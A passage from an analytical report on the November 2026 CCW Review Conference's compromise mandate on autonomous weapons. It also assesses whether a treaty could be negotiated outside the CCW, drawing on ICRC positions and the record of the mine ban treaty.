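| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of unspecified nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The ICRC sided with the faster plans. Before the talks, it asked for binding rules within a year, according to NPR and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported the request, which amounted to a new deadline of late 2027, a year after the original.

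Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year limit. It told states beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

### How the conference went

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure then forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Politico reported that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates got around its veto by talking informally. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working, the main purpose of a Review Conference.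 The final document records these failures but does not name the states responsible.

On Wednesday, halfway through the conference, the ICRC urged governments in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act before people lost meaningful control over force. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in The Jerusalem Post.

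Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules, although none of them had voted against the resolution in October. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Russia was the most visible obstacle, but there would have been no consensus for a treaty even without its obstruction.

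Supporters of a treaty softened their positions late on Friday night. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria did so because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November, although the official documents date the decision to the 20th.

### What the mandate requires

The parties told the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, without deciding what kind it would be. They did not use the word "negotiate". The group must examine how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states apply it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law further. In its report, it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

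The group will meet for ten days a year in Geneva. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its report is due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028. The conference also endorsed the elements from September as the basis for the group's work and added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

The compromise took its end date from Schialer's proposal and its number of meeting days from the American one. It postponed the main dispute, whether the result will be legally binding, until 2028. The GGE must still adopt its report by consensus, so a single state can block a recommendation for a protocol that year. The same rule prevents a majority from choosing guidelines over the objections of treaty supporters. If neither side gives way, the group may make no recommendation on legal form.

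### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She conceded that people could see it as a success or a shortfall, since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. She wanted countries to start work as early as the following Monday on the strongest possible instrument.

Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said states had decided it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

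Nakamitsu's reading has some support in the text. The GGE previously had three years to collect elements, and now has two years to write the instrument. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility". Under the American plan, the parties would have ruled out a protocol.

The campaigners are right that no government has committed to a treaty, or even to negotiating one. Russia and the United States gave up very little, because they can still refuse a protocol in 2028. Better drafting won't prevent a refusal unless their governments change their minds, and the American position has hardened since 2024. The mandate is a failure by the standard of the joint appeal, but it looks better beside the CCW's recent history, since the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

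The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It was somewhat encouraged by how many states had spoken in favour of negotiations, which it considered a strong signal, and again urged states to conclude a treaty quickly. Spoljaric told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Guterres, who joined her in both appeals, leaves office at the end of December, so the ICRC will need his successor's support to make another joint appeal.

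The result may also affect states' patience with the CCW. In October Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention's ability to deal with modern threats. A month later Belgium was among the countries that accepted the compromise.

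## Could a treaty be negotiated outside the CCW?

States could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. They have adopted three other weapons bans outside it since 1997, each without some of the main military powers. The CCW does not require its parties to negotiate within it, and they could keep attending the Geneva talks until 2028 while negotiating elsewhere. It is harder to say how much such a treaty would achieve without the United States, Russia and Israel.

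### Three routes to a treaty

| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | All parties, by consensus | Any one party | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| Conference mandated by the General Assembly | UN members, by vote | A third to a half of the states voting, depending on the majority required, or any participant if the conference works by consensus | Nuclear weapons, 2017 |
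| Free-standing process | The states that choose to take part | Nobody outside the process | Anti-personnel mines, 1997, and cluster munitions, 2008 |

A treaty binds only the states that join it, whether it is negotiated inside or outside the CCW. Russia could let others negotiate a CCW protocol and then refuse to ratify it. A government that blocks the talks also avoids the political pressure from a standard that most other states have accepted.

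In *Code and Conflict*, a paper for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Minor (2025) predicted that the CCW would not agree on a mandate to negotiate. She named Russia and the United States among the states with fixed positions, and concluded that supporters of a treaty would have to "find a different route, sooner or later". Eighteen months later, the Review Conference did not agree on a mandate, as she had predicted.

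The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can veto a proposal there. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference adopted a treaty the following July, though no nuclear-armed state took part. But the Assembly can also require consensus at a conference it convenes, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that text in March 2013. Supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days.

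Supporters of negotiations on autonomous weapons could probably win a vote in the Assembly. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026, and Minor had put the number above 120 in 2025. Abstentions do not count, so 98 votes would reach even a two-thirds majority unless more than 49 states voted against. But some of those governments may prefer to stay with the CCW, and supporting a treaty is easier than voting for a conference that the United States opposes.

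A government can also invite others to negotiate without a UN mandate. Canada did this for anti-personnel mines in October 1996, after states had agreed that May only to tighten the restrictions in a CCW protocol. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007. The host can announce the aim in advance, so a state that rejects it has little reason to come and cannot veto the treaty if it does.

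Both processes were quick. States adopted the mine ban about eleven months after Canada's invitation and the cluster munitions ban fifteen months after Norway's, although each took another year or two to enter into force. The GGE is due only to report in 2028. In October 2026 Gisel told Gault that "multilateral processes take quite some time", while the effects of military AI were already visible on the battlefield.

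An outside process might also produce stronger rules. Before amending the CCW protocol on mines in 1996, states argued at length about mines that deactivate or destroy themselves. Droege and Maya Brehm, an ICRC legal adviser, write in *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) that the ban states adopted outside the CCW a year later makes no exception for these mines. For autonomous weapons, the obvious candidate for a stronger rule is the ban on targeting people, which the GGE left out.

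Stronger rules could keep some countries out of the treaty. Minor observed that several NATO countries had responded well to the Chair's text on human control. Those governments might accept moderate rules in Geneva but stay away from a conference held mainly to negotiate a ban that their largest ally rejects.

States have already done some of the diplomatic groundwork for a treaty process outside the CCW. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 article, lists conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago. The largest, in Vienna in April 2024, drew 144 states. According to the article, these meetings show that many states want a more inclusive forum than the CCW. That may be true, but attending a conference commits a government to very little. Austria, which hosted the Vienna meeting and led the Assembly's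 resolutions, would be a natural choice to organise treaty talks, yet it accepted the CCW compromise in November.

### What Droege has written about new treaties

Droege's opinion of negotiating a treaty outside the CCW can only be inferred from her general writing on how states make new law and why they should keep the treaties they have. Her article on mines does not discuss autonomous weapons or where states should negotiate. The one-line summary of her October 2026 article does not name a forum, and none of the twelve titles on her ICRC author page concerns an outside process. She discussed nuclear and autonomous weapons with the lawyer Eve Massingham on the podcast Law and the Future of War, but the published description of the episode, *The ICRC's perspective on new technology and international humanitarian law*, includes no view on forums.

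Her most relevant academic work is *How international humanitarian law develops* (2022), which she wrote with Eirini Giorgou, another ICRC legal adviser. They explain that IHL develops through treaties, custom, interpretation and non-binding texts, and answer common arguments against developing it further. They concede that the current environment "does not appear propitious" for new binding rules, but consider such rules "both necessary and possible". This suggests Droege does not think states must wait for better relations between the major powers, but it is unclear from this work whether she would go ahead without those powers.

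Droege and Giorgou returned to the subject in a podcast with Elizabeth Rushing, the editor of the ICRC's law blog. The French transcript, *Comment le droit international humanitaire a-t-il été élaboré* (Droege, Rushing and Giorgou, 2023), describes five major stages in the history of IHL, beginning with the 1864 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers. The speakers add that there may have been a further turning point in how states make treaties.

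The article on mines comes closest to addressing treaties that major powers refuse to join. Droege and Brehm wrote it in March 2025, when several European governments were considering leaving the mine ban because Russia had never accepted it. They reject the complaint that obeying the law puts an army at a disadvantage. They argue that humanitarian limits still serve a government's interest when its enemy ignores them, partly because the limits help protect its own civilians.

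They also point to the treaty's influence on outsiders. It had 165 parties that month, and some other states and 54 armed groups had formally adopted its rules as policy. Judging from what she wrote about mines, Droege would probably see value in an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia or the United States. What she wrote doesn't show whether she would prefer to negotiate one in Geneva, in New York or through a free-standing process.

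One weakness in the comparison with mines is that governments have a stronger reason to refuse a ban on autonomous weapons that their enemies have not joined. Droege and Brehm rely heavily on a 1996 study for the ICRC, which reviewed 26 conflicts and concluded that anti-personnel mines had only "limited military utility". An army loses little by giving up such a weapon, even if its enemy keeps it. Autonomous weapons, however, are useful where jamming cuts the operator's link.

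### The ICRC's preferred forum

The ICRC preferred the CCW in 2026. In its June advocacy paper, it asked states to launch negotiations on a new protocol at the Review Conference. It gave the General Assembly only the supporting role of reaffirming in a resolution that negotiations were urgent. In August, Guterres and Spoljaric called the conference the "clearest path available".

This preference seems practical, not a matter of principle. In May 2025 Spoljaric was open to "other settings", and the advocacy paper lists the bans on landmines and cluster munitions among the treaties that worked, even though states negotiated both outside the CCW.

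By early December 2026 there was no clear sign that the ICRC had endorsed another forum. It renewed its call for a treaty after the conference, and Spoljaric told the Security Council on 24 November that human control was needed, but both statements could apply to any forum. The ICRC may have reason to wait, since openly supporting a rival process could reduce its influence over the text that the GGE will draft in 2027.

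### What a treaty could do without the major powers

The main objection to a treaty outside the CCW is that it would cover few of the weapons that matter. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, for example, the treaty would limit drones on only one side of the war in which armies have reportedly used autonomy most aggressively. The governments most willing to join might be those with the fewest autonomous weapons.

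Spoljaric answered this kind of objection at the Vienna conference, in a speech published by the ICRC (2024). She said states had adopted seven new IHL treaties in three decades, and that these saved lives "even if they are not ratified by all states". She said they had also influenced government policy and the choices of the defence industry worldwide, but gave no examples. Minor agrees that rules would reduce the risks even if some states refused to join. Schwarz and Dorsey make the more modest claim that a binding instrument is possible "even if some states resist it". It is more modest because states can adopt a treaty that has little effect.

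The history of poison gas gives Spoljaric some support. In a note to *How international humanitarian law develops*, Droege and Giorgou credit the 1925 Geneva Protocol with largely sparing soldiers and civilians from gas in the Second World War. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the protocol. The United States did not use gas in combat, but Japan used it in China. Fear of retaliation is a plausible alternative explanation for the difference, because China could not retaliate with gas, whereas Germany and Japan had to expect that the Allies would.

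A treaty can also affect states that do not join it by contributing to customary law, which binds states without their signature once enough of them follow a rule and accept it as law. Droege and Giorgou note that most provisions of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions have counterparts in customary law. The United States never ratified that protocol but accepts many of its rules. However, custom usually takes a long time to form, and a state that objects consistently from the start, as Russia and the United States have already begun to do, can argue that a new rule does not apply to it.

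The effect on industry is harder to predict. Some of the scientists and engineers who have warned about autonomous weapons might welcome a legal reason to refuse certain work. But Minor found in 2025 that some companies had begun to promote weapons with less human control and others had dropped their restrictions on military uses of AI. A treaty could stop manufacturers in member states from building prohibited weapons and might discourage foreign investors, but an American or Russian company could still sell them to its own army.

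### The mine ban under pressure

The mine ban is the best available test of these arguments because it is old enough to have results and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Droege and Brehm credit it with a drastic fall in casualties and the destruction of millions of stockpiled mines. Thirty member states that once had minefields have declared themselves mine-free.

The Mine Ban Treaty may also have restrained the United States, which is not a party. Droege and Brehm describe the American plan of late 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine as unprecedented. If they are right, the United States had avoided such transfers for more than two decades. But the plan also shows how easily a government can abandon this restraint when it has not joined the treaty.

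Recent casualties are better evidence for the sceptics. In 2023, monitors recorded 833 deaths and injuries from factory-made anti-personnel mines, the most since 2011. The main cause was extensive use in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but there was also new use in Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, none of which is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia's membership of a weaker agreement, the amended CCW protocol on mines, did not prevent this either, since the protocol restricts anti-personnel mines but allows armies to use them.

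By November 2025, five states had submitted withdrawals from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, citing national security and military necessity, according to *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025). At least one other had tried to "suspend" the treaty. Toombs, in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, names Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among those leaving; the other two were Finland and Poland. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so all five should have left by the end of May 2026.

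The five states that left the mine ban treaty are only about 3% of its membership, and most governments have kept their promise. But all five border Russia, and they left because they thought they might need the weapon. Droege and Brehm had cited the commanders of the Latvian and Estonian armed forces to support the view that mines are of little use, but both countries withdrew anyway. The effect on other members is still uncertain. In the ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026), the heads of four Nordic Red Cross societies warned that leaving weakens the protection of civilians and erodes long-standing norms, and urged the remaining Nordic governments to stay.

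Spoljaric is right that a treaty can save lives without universal membership, but the withdrawals show that members may leave when a powerful neighbour hasn't joined. An autonomous weapons treaty would face this problem even within the CCW, because states can also leave a CCW protocol. The problem would be worse for a treaty negotiated outside the CCW if fewer military powers joined it.

The ICRC's proposal might be easier for frontline states to accept than a total ban, because it would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks and radars. But Finland decided to leave the mine ban treaty even though that treaty offered a similar compromise. It allows anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by hand, including the "ice mines" that Finland used against the Soviet Union in the Winter War.
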